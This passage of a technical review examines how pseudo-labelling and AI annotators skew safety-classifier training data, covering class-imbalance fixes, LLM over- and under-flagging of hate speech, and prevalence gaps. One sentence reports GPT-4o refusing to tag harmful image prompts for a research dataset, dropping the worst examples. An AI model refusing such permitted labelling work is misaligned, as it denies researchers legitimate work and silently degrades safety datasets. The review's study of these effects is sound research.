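Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, asked which groups of examples benefit. For each group they compared three models. The baseline trains on the small labelled set, the semi-supervised model also uses pseudo-labels, and the ideal model has the true label for every example. The *benefit ratio* is the share of the possible improvement that pseudo-labels deliver:

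$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each $a$ is a model's accuracy on the group. If the baseline gets 60% right, the ideal model 80% and the semi-supervised model 75%, the ratio is 0.75. If pseudo-labels push accuracy down to 55%, it is −0.25.

Pseudo-labels give a group more examples to learn from, but some of those examples have wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues derived a rough formula for this trade-off by comparing worst-case error bounds:

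$$\widehat{\text{BR}} = 1 - \frac{\eta}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels in the group's training data, $n$ is the number of human-labelled examples, $N$ is the total number with pseudo-labels included, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that a bound fails. With $n = 100$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta \approx 0.20$. The ratio is then about 0.5 if 10% of the labels are wrong and about −0.5 if 30% are wrong, in which case the group would have been better off without pseudo-labels. The derivation covers a single round and compares upper limits on error, so the exact values are not predictions, but the direction is plausible.

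The experimental results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, classes with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. Some of the weakest classes gained almost nothing. The researchers made every class the same size, so the differences came from difficulty rather than rarity.

Their test closest to safety data used online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They started with 400 labelled comments and grouped the test comments by label and by the race mentioned. Five of the eight groups had benefit ratios between 22% and 29%. The ratio was −10% for toxic comments that mentioned white people, −8% for non-toxic comments that mentioned black people and −14% for non-toxic comments that mentioned Latino people. Pseudo-labels therefore made the model miss more toxic comments in the first of these three groups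 and flag more harmless comments in the other two.

Balancing the groups in both the labelled and unlabelled data left one negative ratio, and doubling the number of labelled comments to 800 removed it. But many of these figures look like fractions with small denominators (3.85% is 1/26 and 7.69% is 1/13), so a few comments could turn a gain into a loss.

### Keeping more labels from rare classes

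Wei and colleagues' repair takes advantage of the high precision of rare labels. It is self-training with FixMatch training the model in each round, except that it keeps a larger share of the pseudo-labels from rare classes. Number the classes from 1 (largest) to $L$ (smallest), and let $N_l$ be the number of human-labelled examples of class $l$. The share of class $l$'s pseudo-labels to keep is

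$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The index runs backwards, so each class's rate depends on the size of the class at the opposite end of the ranking. For the smallest class the fraction is $N_1/N_1 = 1$, and all its pseudo-labels stay. For the largest it is 1/100, and with $\alpha = 1/3$ only the most confident pseudo-labels stay, about 22% of them.

Setting $\alpha = 0$ keeps every pseudo-label, which is plain self-training, and accuracy did not improve over repeated rounds. Setting $\alpha = 1$ made the selection too aggressive. After the tenth round, recall on the smallest class had risen from 55.0% to 71.1%, but seven of the other nine classes had become much worse and average accuracy had fallen by 3 points. This result covers multiple rounds of training, although on images, and the drift was towards the minority class.

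### Lowering the threshold for weak classes

Another approach gives each class its own confidence threshold. *FlexMatch* (2021) lowers the threshold for classes that are hard to learn. It estimates difficulty by counting how many unlabelled examples the model confidently assigns to each class (*Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition*, 2023).

A class can have a low count because it is hard or because it is rare. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) points out that FlexMatch assumes equal class sizes. If the threshold shrinks in proportion to the count, a class with a tenth as many confident examples as the largest, simply because it is rare, would have its threshold cut from 0.95 to 0.095. With ten classes, the top probability is never below 0.1, so every example the model tentatively assigns to that class would pass.

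*Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment* (2024) describes Adsh, a method that avoids this by keeping a similar proportion of each class's pseudo-labels, even when the classes differ in size. If 60% of the harassment labels pass their confidence threshold, Adsh lowers the self-harm threshold until about 60% of the self-harm labels pass too.

Lower thresholds let in more wrong pseudo-labels. *InPL* (2023) found that lowering FixMatch's threshold for all classes significantly hurt precision. *DeCrisisMB* (2023) found that a method that adapts the threshold to each class produced more pseudo-labels for weak classes in tweets about crises, but the quality of those labels fell. No threshold can correct the label of a self-harm message whose most probable label is harassment, because a threshold only decides whether to keep a label, and changing the label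 requires changing the scores.

### Distribution alignment

Distribution alignment compares how often the model predicts each class with how often it should. It multiplies each probability by the ratio of the target share to the current predicted share, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde q(y) \;\propto\; q(y)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{current}}(y)}$$

Suppose a model gives an example a probability of 0.6 for the majority class and 0.4 for the minority class. The target shares are 0.9 and 0.1, but the model's predictions currently average 0.95 and 0.05. The corrected scores are

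$$0.6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.95} \approx 0.57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times \frac{0.1}{0.05} = 0.80$$

Dividing by their sum gives the minority class 0.58, so the label flips.

FixMatch would still discard this example, since 0.58 is well below its 0.95 threshold. But the correction also changes which examples pass. It raises a minority score of 0.90 to 0.95, which is enough to pass, while a majority score needs to start at about 0.98.

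Wei and colleagues combined alignment with their selection rule and called the result CReST+. They also made the target more even over time by raising the shares to a power $t$ and rescaling. With $t = 0.5$, target shares of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Using $t = 0.5$ from the start gave the best accuracy after one round but no further gains, because it produced too many wrong minority labels. Lowering $t$ gradually from 1 to 0.5 over six rounds worked better. The table gives recall on the balanced test set.

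| Class | FixMatch | With class-weighted selection | With selection and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 98.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| Second smallest | 8.9% | 47.0% | 60.3% |
| Smallest | 7.2% | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| Average of all ten | 64.9% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

These are big gains for the rare classes, but a balanced test set understates the extra errors on common classes. The unlabelled pool had about 4,500 images of the largest class and 45 of the smallest. In that pool, CReST+ raised recall on the smallest class from 22.2% to 75.6%, so 24 more images were labelled correctly. Recall on the largest class fell from 98.5% to 92.2%, a loss of about 280 correct labels. Weighted by the real class sizes, overall accuracy fell from roughly 92% to 89%. That may be a good trade for a rare and serious harm, but moderators would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

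DebiasPL, a correction by Wang, Wu and colleagues, keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the model's predictions and subtracts $\lambda \log \hat p$ from the raw scores, which penalises classes the model predicts often. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, the minority probability in the example above would be 0.74, higher than with alignment. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is the same as alignment with equal target shares. DebiasPL therefore pushes predictions towards equal class shares, although nobody has to specify a target.

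Wang, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy from 86.1% to 94.6% on balanced CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. On a version with a hundredfold imbalance, they raised it from 67.3% to 79.2%, about the same as CReST+. The test set was again balanced, so the preference for even classes raised accuracy.

### When the target is wrong

The main objection to distribution alignment is that it needs the true class shares. Researchers usually take them from the labelled set and assume that the unlabelled data have the same mix. Safety developers often break that assumption by deliberately adding extra harmful examples to their labelled data.

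Suppose harmful messages make up 5% of traffic and the model predicts exactly that share, but half of the labelled set is harmful. Alignment then adjusts the model's predictions toward a 50% share. A message with a 10% probability of being harmful gets a corrected probability of 68%, and any message above 5% gets the harmful label. The correction turns a labeller that predicted the right share into one that raises many false alarms. A random sample with human labels could supply a better target, but it would have to be very large for a rare harm.

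Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme mismatch between class sizes in the labelled and unlabelled data in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier*. The largest labelled class had 1,500 labelled images and only 30 unlabelled ones, while the smallest had 15 labelled images and 3,000 unlabelled ones. Moderation would face a similar mismatch if a harm was rare when people labelled the data and then suddenly became common.

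They reported two averages of recall over the ten classes. The ordinary average can stay high when recall for one class is close to zero, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten recalls) drops sharply. Training on the labelled images alone gave an ordinary average of 58.8% and a geometric mean of 51.0%. Adding pseudo-labels with FixMatch raised the ordinary average to 65.5% but cut the geometric mean to 26.0%, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary average would have thought that pseudo-labels helped.

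CReST+ could not run in this test because it needs the class shares of the unlabelled data. Wang, Jia and colleagues' own method, L2AC, reached 82.2% and 81.7%. It attaches a small extra network to the classifier during training. Together they fit the skewed data, while a separate step adjusts the extra network so that the classifier alone does well on batches of human-labelled images with equal numbers from each class. The developer then removes the extra network, which also removes much of the skew. The method needs no new labels, but it depends heavily on the few human-labelled examples of the rare class.

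### Unknown shares

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly treats the share of each class in the unlabelled data as unknown. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), for instance, makes no assumption about these shares and tests on several class mixes.

*Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to know the class shares of the unlabelled data. Its method, CPG, accepts a pseudo-label only if the model is confident about both a lightly and a heavily altered copy of the image and gives both the same label. Accepted images join the labelled set. The developer can count each class's share $P_y$ of that set, and the training loss adds $\ln P_y$ to the class's score. This term favours common classes during training, so the model doesn't have to build that advantage into its own scores. When the developer removes the term afterwards, the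 scores no longer favour common classes.

CPG beat earlier methods by up to 16 percentage points, but it needs a reasonable number of labels. In *Beyond Distribution Estimation*, Hou, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the labels on CIFAR-10 to four per class and compared methods on three kinds of unlabelled data, two of them uneven mixes in which the largest class was 150 times the size of the smallest. FreeMatch is a successor to FixMatch that nudges predictions towards equal shares for each class, and SAGE is their own method.

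| Unlabelled data | FixMatch | FreeMatch | CPG | SAGE | True labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 58.8% | 69.9% | 62.2% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| Long tail of rare classes | 45.3% | 46.9% | 49.1% | 59.3% | 75.8% |
| Arbitrary mix | 48.4% | 45.4% | 50.2% | 61.2% | 76.0% |

FreeMatch's bias toward equal classes raised accuracy by 11 points when the classes were equal. It made little difference on the uneven mixes, given that results varied by several points between runs. Hou, Ma and colleagues found that the same bias led to "massive false positives" on a collection of house numbers with an arbitrary class mix. SimPro, a method that estimates class shares from confident pseudo-labels, averaged 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, not much better than guessing among ten classes.

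SAGE relies less on pseudo-labels. It compares unlabelled images with one another and trains similar ones to have similar internal representations. It also sends the pseudo-labels to a separate output layer, so the layer making the final decisions learns only from human labels. This separation alone added 4 points on average and would be easy to copy in a safety classifier. Comparing images is riskier for rare harms. The researchers acknowledge that SAGE may fail when a class has so few examples that most of their neighbours belong to the majority.

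Using the class shares in the labelled data as a target still works well when those shares are right. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when the average prediction in a batch departs from them. With a tenfold imbalance and labels for 2% of the images, the penalty raised FixMatch's accuracy from 80.8% to 81.9%, while CReST+ lowered it to 79.6%. With a hundredfold imbalance and 20% of the labels, both methods improved on FixMatch by about 2 points. CReST's large gains of 2021 therefore don't hold in every setting, and Akiba and colleagues concede that their own method may do worse if the labelled and unlabelled shares differ.

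All of these repairs also assume that every unlabelled example belongs to a known class. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) notes that methods for imbalanced data perform poorly when some examples don't. Moderation systems face this problem whenever people invent a new kind of abuse. A confident model will assign the new examples to an existing category, and correcting the proportions of the existing categories cannot recover them.

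## Which harms language models miss or over-report as annotators

A confidence threshold cannot recover threats that the first labeller marked "harmless", so errors in a single round of labelling matter even before any retraining. Language models make lopsided errors when they label harmful text, but the direction varies between studies. In recent work, over-flagging is at least as common as the under-flagging that would make rare harms disappear.

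### Where a skew can come from

The most direct cause is a *fallback label*, the label an annotator uses when unsure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, and a model has low confidence on 60 of those and on about 100 of the 900 harmless ones. If the prompt sets "not hateful" as the fallback, the model misses the 60 hateful comments but wrongly flags none of the 100 or so harmless ones. If the fallback is "hateful", it catches all 60 but also flags those harmless comments. The same model can therefore miss hateful comments or over-report them depending on one line of the prompt.

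A closed list of categories has a similar effect, because the annotator must still give one label to a message that fits two categories or none. The easy choice is "other" or the most familiar category.

Implicit harm is harder to label with confidence. A veiled threat contains few of the words that usually mark threats, so a model that relies on vocabulary will miss it, and will also flag harmless messages that use those words. Labeling is also less certain in languages that the model's training data covers poorly, so the model will use any fallback label more often.

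Safety training, which teaches chatbots to avoid harmful content, might make a model flag too much, and it can also make a model refuse to label at all. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, asked GPT-4o to tag harmful image prompts by theme, and it sometimes replied that it could not, particularly for child harm and for violence and extremism. If a pipeline drops the examples its labeller refuses, the dataset loses some of the worst material even though none of it was mislabelled.

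### Bengali comments and the instruction to answer "No"

The clearest evidence of under-flagging comes from *MultiSoc-4D*, by Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026). They collected more than 58,000 mostly Bengali comments from six social media platforms and had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label a quarter each. Every comment got a topic, a sentiment, and a yes or no for hatefulness and for sarcasm. When a comment was ambiguous or lacked context, annotators were told to choose "Other" for topic, "Neutral" for sentiment, and "No" for both hatefulness and sarcasm. Human annotators then labelled 500 of the comments under the same guidelines, and the table compares their counts with the four models' counts.

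| Label | Humans | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Topic "Other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

The paper's headline finding is that the models failed to detect 79% of the hateful comments. That figure comes from subtracting an average model count of 9.25 from the human count of 46, then dividing the difference, 36.75, by 46. But the four model counts in the table average 14, which gives 70%.

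Neither number is a miss rate, because the calculation never checks whether the models and the humans picked the same comments. If $M$ is the model's count, $H$ the human count, $R$ the model's recall and $P$ its precision, the number of correct hateful labels is both $R \times H$ and $P \times M$. Therefore

$$\frac{M}{H} = \frac{R}{P}$$

ChatGPT's ratio is 9/46, or about 20%, but its recall is that high only if all nine of its labels were right. If six were right, its recall is 13%. The counts therefore show that Claude missed at least 43% of the hateful comments, ChatGPT at least 80%, Gemini at least 76% and Grok at least 78%. The true figures could be higher, so the headline may well be correct, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish it.

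Three of the four models missed at least three quarters of the comments that people considered hateful, though these were not especially rare (9% of the sample).

The cause of the problem is less clear than its size. Pramanik and colleagues call the effect "instruction-induced label collapse", but they report no run without the fallback rule, and the humans had the same rule and still marked 46 comments. Claude's results also fit this explanation poorly. With the same instructions, it used "Other" and "Neutral" far less than the humans did, and it found 231 comments negative while the humans found 90. The rule may still have caused much of the problem in the other three models, whose prompt also told them to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. The prompt also included a whole file of comments and required a finished file in return, which might have encouraged shortcuts.

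Pramanik and colleagues also suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to call anything hateful. The usual suspicion is that it makes models too quick to do so. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

An alternative to "No when unsure" is a separate label for doubt. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models a hate-speech question and had them give a probability for each of "yes", "no" and "unclear". "Unclear" was the most common human answer for 187 of the 2,974 comments, and a forced yes or no would have hidden all of these. For all three models, the full probabilities matched the spread of human votes better than the single most probable label did. For Claude Sonnet 5, a standard measure of the mismatch fell from 0.232 to 0.178. Wang and Li did not compare prompts with and without a fallback rule, so their result shows only that some of the lost information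 can be recovered.

### Four models that agree on "No"

Developers often check AI labels by having several models label the same examples. On the Bengali comments, this check would have been falsely reassuring because the models' agreement came almost entirely from the "not hateful" labels. All four models labelled a shared fifth of the dataset, and they were unanimous on 95% of the "not hateful" labels but only about 1% of the "hateful" ones. For sarcasm, the figures were 96% for "not sarcastic" and zero for "sarcastic".

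High agreement is easy to reach when one answer dominates. Imagine annotators who each mark a random 3% of comments as sarcastic without reading them. Any two of them would still agree on 94% of the comments, nearly always on "No". The usual correction is a statistic called *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

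The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the careless annotators would score 0. The four models scored −0.001 on sarcasm. They scored just under 0.39 on hatefulness, so they agreed somewhat, but not strongly, on which comments were hateful.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement caused by shared mistakes, which only a comparison with human labels can reveal.

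Weak language coverage does not always produce a collapse like this. In *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's safety judgements on 3,000 model answers in South Asian languages, and their agreement with it averaged a kappa of about 0.64. Many disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an answer was "ambiguous" or "unsafe". One of the four labels was "refusal", which is easy to recognise and may have raised the kappa. A single kappa can't show whether GPT-4o leaned towards "safe" or "unsafe".

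### Judges that flag too much

GPT-5-mini, by contrast, over-reported hate speech in a test on English text. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, reran a benchmark of hate speech written by language models about 34 identity groups, and wanted to replace the human annotators with an AI judge. They first tested GPT-5-mini as the judge on 7,838 texts from the original benchmark that people had already labelled. It labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful.

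The model wrongly flagged roughly 18% of the harmless texts and cleared about 7% of the hateful ones, so the share labelled as hate rose from 46% to 52%. Recall was 92% and precision 82%. On 900 newly generated texts, false alarms again outnumbered misses, 58 to 19.

Ordinary traffic is probably much easier to judge than the benchmark, where the false-alarm rate was 18%. The harmless texts in the benchmark all concerned identity groups, and many came from prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, which Becker and colleagues note can produce profanity that is not hateful. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 29% of the texts written by OPT, an older model, but on only 6% of those written by GPT-3.5. If the 18% rate did hold on ordinary traffic and 1% of messages were hateful, the judge would label nearly 19% of messages as hate, and about 95% of those labels would be wrong.

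The judge's performance also varied with the group a text was about. Its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.75 for texts about Asian people. An average over all groups would hide that difference, and we can't tell from the F1 score whether the judge missed more hate against Asian people or flagged more harmless text about them.

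The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single question about anti-immigrant hostility, it marked 30.2% of nearly 26,000 German TikTok comments as hostile. When they split the task into two questions, it marked 21.8%. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, marked 30.6% even with two questions. The extra flags were concentrated in comments about border control and economic competition, where criticism of a policy is easy to mistake for hostility towards a group.

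The human annotators labelled a sample that the researchers had enriched with comments GPT-5.2 had already flagged under the single-question prompt. They marked 21.7% of it, which matches the rate for the two-question prompt, but they would probably have marked a smaller share of the whole pool. Even this better prompt may therefore over-flag somewhat.

### Errors in both directions

AI labels can also contain many errors with little skew. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 of the hardest prompts in WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts for training safety classifiers. Of these 1,275 prompts, the students changed 15.2% from "safe" to "harmful" and 12.3% from "harmful" to "safe". They therefore overturned 27.5% of the labels but raised the share of harmful prompts by only about 3 points.

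The rates apply only to borderline prompts from WildGuardMix. The researchers trained three small classifiers on part of the dataset and kept only prompts with an average predicted harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. The student annotators also found these prompts hard. Their kappa was 0.55, which for two labels means that two students disagreed on roughly a fifth of the prompts. A good part of the 27.5% is therefore probably ordinary disagreement rather than AI error.

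When a prompt hid its purpose behind a role-play or a cover story, the students changed "safe" to "harmful" in 18.7% of cases, compared with 7.0% for plain prompts. This fits the idea that models miss implicit harm more than people do. Labels can therefore have almost no overall skew and still err in one direction on a particular kind of prompt.

### What the prevalence gap measures

The *prevalence gap* is the share of examples to which a model gives a label minus the share to which humans give it. It equals false alarms minus misses, as a share of all examples, so its sign determines whether a category grows or shrinks in the first round of a labelling loop. For ChatGPT on hateful Bengali comments, the gap is 1.8% minus 9.2%, or −7.4 percentage points. For GPT-5-mini on the hate-speech benchmark, it is about +5.7 points.

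F1 can't detect it, because F1 treats precision and recall alike:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Swapping the two leaves the score unchanged but turns a surplus of labels into a shortage. Here are three invented labellers for a category with 1,000 true cases:

| Recall | Precision | F1 | Labels assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 1,500 |
| 72% | 72% | 0.72 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.72 | 667 |

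A developer choosing among these labellers by F1 would have no reason to prefer one, although the first would inflate the category by half and the last would shrink it by a third. The middle labeller has no prevalence gap but still misses 280 cases, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that the labels are good either.

Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, used prevalence gaps to audit six models that labelled American texts about homelessness. Trained annotators had labelled 1,698 posts, news passages and council speeches, choosing all that applied from 16 labels. Every model overused the label for "not in my backyard" attitudes, meaning opposition to shelters or housing nearby, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Every model also underused the label for factual claims, by 30.5 points on average.

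| Label | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not in my backyard" | +4.0 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +27.4 | +11.5 |
| Harmful generalisation | +9.8 | +9.8 | 0.0 | +27.2 | +11.1 |
| Factual claim | −7.6 | −1.2 | −34.3 | −23.2 | −30.5 |

This is nearly the opposite of majority-category drift. One of the six models underused "factual claim" by 61.9 points, so humans must have applied it to at least 62% of the texts, which makes it a majority category. "Not in my backyard" appears to have only 42 human-labelled cases, about 2.5% of the total. If so, the models applied that rare label more than five times as often as the humans did. (A text could carry several labels, so the models were not moving texts from the common label to the rare one.)

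F1 was a poor predictor of these gaps. Averaged over labels and sources, Qwen's F1 was about 10 points below GPT-4.1's, but its gap on "not in my backyard" was seven times as large as GPT-4.1's. Grok 4 also scored well below GPT-4.1 on F1, yet it had the smallest gap of any model on that label.

The false positives suggest why the models overused the label. Karr and colleagues collected 117 texts that at least three models had wrongly given the label. Nearly 90% contained words about housing or homelessness, against 72% of the texts correctly left without the label, and 32.5% contained a question mark, against 9.7%. Only 8.5% contained a verb of opposition. The models seem to have mistaken talk about housing for opposition to it. One mislabelled post complained that everybody wants affordable housing but nobody will give up the two-car garage. The analysis counts words that occur together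 and doesn't establish what the models relied on, but this mistake could plausibly make a rare label appear more common.

A gap measured in percentage points can look small even when a labeller misses most cases of a rare harm. If a harm makes up 0.1% of messages, a labeller that misses every case has a gap of only −0.1 points. The ratio of the labeller's share to the actual share is more useful for rare harms, and in this example it would be zero. A developer who has measured the gap against human labels can statistically correct the estimated total, but the correction doesn't identify which messages the model mislabelled.

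### Whose judgement the labels follow

A labeller might also favour the majority by agreeing more often with annotators from majority groups. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) looked for this in four datasets that record who gave each label. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the toxicity, offensiveness or politeness of comments and emails, each with three different prompts. The researchers then estimated how a model's chance of agreeing with an annotator depended on the annotator's gender, race and education.

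The differences between groups were small, with the estimated probability of a model agreeing with a member of any group staying between 0.46 and 0.55. Which group the models agreed with more depended on the dataset. They agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the human annotators was by far the strongest predictor of disagreement with the model. When people split over a comment, the model was likely to disagree with any given one of them.

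This is good evidence against a large, consistent tilt towards white, male or college-educated annotators in these tasks. But the groups are broad. "Non-white" combines people who may disagree with one another, so a small group with unusual views could go unnoticed.

Equal agreement also does not imply good recall. A model that called every comment harmless would agree equally often with any two groups that marked the same share of comments as toxic. Both results can be right, because Brown and colleagues measured whose opinions the labels resemble, while the Bengali study measured how often a given kind of content receives the correct label.

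### Confusing one harm with another

Most of this evidence concerns how well models distinguish harmful content from harmless content. Less is known about how often they correctly label content as harmful but assign it to the wrong category of harm. Some pipelines rely on a model to assign these categories, as when GPT-4.1 sorted the unsafe examples for GLiGuard into 14 kinds of harm.

Bavalatti and colleagues pooled 119,561 prompts from eight datasets on the safety of image generators and had GPT-4o mini assign each to one of 18 categories. Its instructions defined each category and gave three examples of it. The model labeled 49% of the prompts as sexual content and no more than 8% as any other kind of harm. The researchers then checked 1,316 of the labels by hand, including at least 30 from each category.

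| Label from GPT-4o mini | Labels checked | Estimated share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 491 | 96% | 94–97% |
| Criminal activities | 30 | 91% | 79–98% |
| Violence and extremism | 33 | 77% | 62–89% |
| Hate and toxicity | 77 | 75% | 65–84% |
| Self-harm | 30 | 62% | 45–78% |
| Harmful, other | 66 | 49% | 37–60% |
| Fundamental rights | 31 | 39% | 24–56% |

Language models labeled the common harm well, but not most of the rare ones. Criminal activities was an exception among the rare harms, though the intervals are wide. The label "Harmful, other", a fallback for harms outside the main scheme, was wrong about half the time.

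These figures measure precision. CReST's fix is to add every example with a rare label to the training data, which would be risky here because only about 62% of the self-harm labels are right.

Recall is harder to estimate from this study because the checkers started from the model's labels, so they could not count the self-harm prompts it had put in other categories. The closest substitute is to compare the model's labels with the datasets' original labels. The model put most prompts originally labeled discrimination or bias under sexual content, and a high proportion of those labeled criminal activity under economic harm. The first shift moves prompts from a rare harm into the dominant one, which is the drift that developers worry about.

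Still, this evidence is weak, because the original authors had defined their labels loosely and inconsistently. Many prompts also belonged in several categories, and Bavalatti and colleagues found this overlap in all the rarer categories. A sexualised picture meant to demean an ethnic group is both sexual content and discrimination, so a system that allows only one label per prompt loses one of them. Bavalatti and colleagues recommend allowing several labels, which would prevent this loss.

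Broad categories also cause labelling errors. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 comments with six possible labels: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. F1 scores were often below 0.45. The researchers then removed labels one at a time for the smallest model in each family. Scores rose as the list got shorter, as expected with fewer ways to be wrong, but removing "offensive" helped the most. Nearly every violent threat is also offensive, so the models probably had trouble telling that label from the narrower ones.

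The results also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 31% of comments inconsistently when its assigned identity changed from "journalist" to "not journalist". Most of the 17 models are now old, so the low scores may not hold for current ones, but the categories would still overlap for any labeller.

The gap between noticing a harm and naming it is even wider in newer work on AI agents. *ATBench* (2026) contains records of agents carrying out tasks and tests whether models can diagnose the unsafe ones. The best model named the correct type of failure 16.5% of the time. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety labelled a sample of 50 records. Two of them matched the reference labels for type of failure on 70% and 60% of the records. The three averaged about 85% on the source of the risk and the resulting harm, so the type of failure seems to have been the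 hardest to name for people as well.

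## Training safety classifiers on AI labels

A classifier trained on AI labels may copy the labeller's mistakes, smooth some of them out, or add its own. In one experiment on hateful text, AI labels made the classifier much worse, apparently most on the rare classes. In another, they improved its performance on the minority class.

### When AI labels did worse

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model that developers often turn into a classifier, on up to 5,000 examples from each of four datasets. The labels came from humans or from one of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Toxic, the dataset closest to safety work, contains tweets that crowdworkers sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Most of the tweets are offensive language, so the majority category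 is a type of harmful content.

The main score is *macro-F1*, which is the F1 score for each class, averaged with equal weight however rare the class is:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}$$

Suppose a classifier has an F1 of 0.95 on offensive language, 0.85 on "neither" and 0.46 on hate speech. Its macro-F1 is about 0.75. If it stopped recognising hate speech altogether and its other two scores stayed the same, its macro-F1 would fall to 0.60, but its accuracy would hardly change if hate speech was rare.

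The table shows the results on Toxic, averaged over five training runs, with macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Source of the training labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 91.1% | 75.2 |
| 3B model | 86.9% | 65.2 |
| 7B model | 83.9% | 56.5 |
| 7B model, with its least certain labels replaced by human ones | 81.6% | 61.4 |
| 7B model, with its inconsistent labels replaced by human ones | 89.2% | 74.1 |

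Macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy, which suggests that the rare classes suffered most. Lu and Smith also checked errors by hand and found that both the labelling model and the classifier trained on its labels did worse on minority classes, but they don't give recall for each class. A classifier that never gets one of three classes right can have a macro-F1 of at most 66.7. Both AI-trained classifiers scored low enough to have failed completely on one class, but smaller failures on all three could produce the same scores.

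The larger labeller did worse than the smaller one on Toxic but much better on product descriptions and political manifestos, so labeller size alone doesn't explain the drop. On film reviews, which were split evenly between two classes, using AI labels lowered macro-F1 by less than one point.

### Teacher bias and estimation error

Lu and Smith split the classifier's expected error into two parts. Let $P$ be the true probabilities of the labels for a given text, $P_S$ the labelling model's probabilities and $\hat P$ the trained classifier's. Then

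$$\text{Error} \;\approx\; \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and it is zero when they are identical. The left-hand term is the teacher's bias. The right-hand term is estimation error, the distance between student and teacher that remains because the student was trained on a limited number of examples.

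Suppose people would label 40% of a certain kind of tweet as hate speech, but the labelling model labels only 20% that way. A classifier trained on 100 of these AI-labelled tweets might learn a rate of 16% or 24%. With a million, it will learn 20%, which is still half the human rate. Adding more AI labels reduces the estimation error but not the labelling model's bias. This fits Lu and Smith's finding that, as they enlarged the training sets, performance levelled off earlier with AI labels than with human ones.

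They tried two ways to reduce the bias by replacing some of the 7B model's labels with human ones. *Entropy filtering* picks the labels the model was least certain about, using

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. This recovered only about a quarter of the lost macro-F1. The other method was to label each tweet several times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and to use a human label wherever the answer changed. It recovered about 94%.

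A likely reason for the difference is that entropy filtering can't find mistakes the model is confident about. The consistency check can find some of them, because a confident answer may still change when the prompt does. But Lu and Smith don't report how many labels the check replaced, so it may have done better because it used more human labels. The check also multiplies the cost of labelling, and it left individual decisions less stable than human labels did. With human labels, 88.5% of test tweets received the same classification in all five training runs, compared with 77.2% after the consistency check.

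### When AI labels did better

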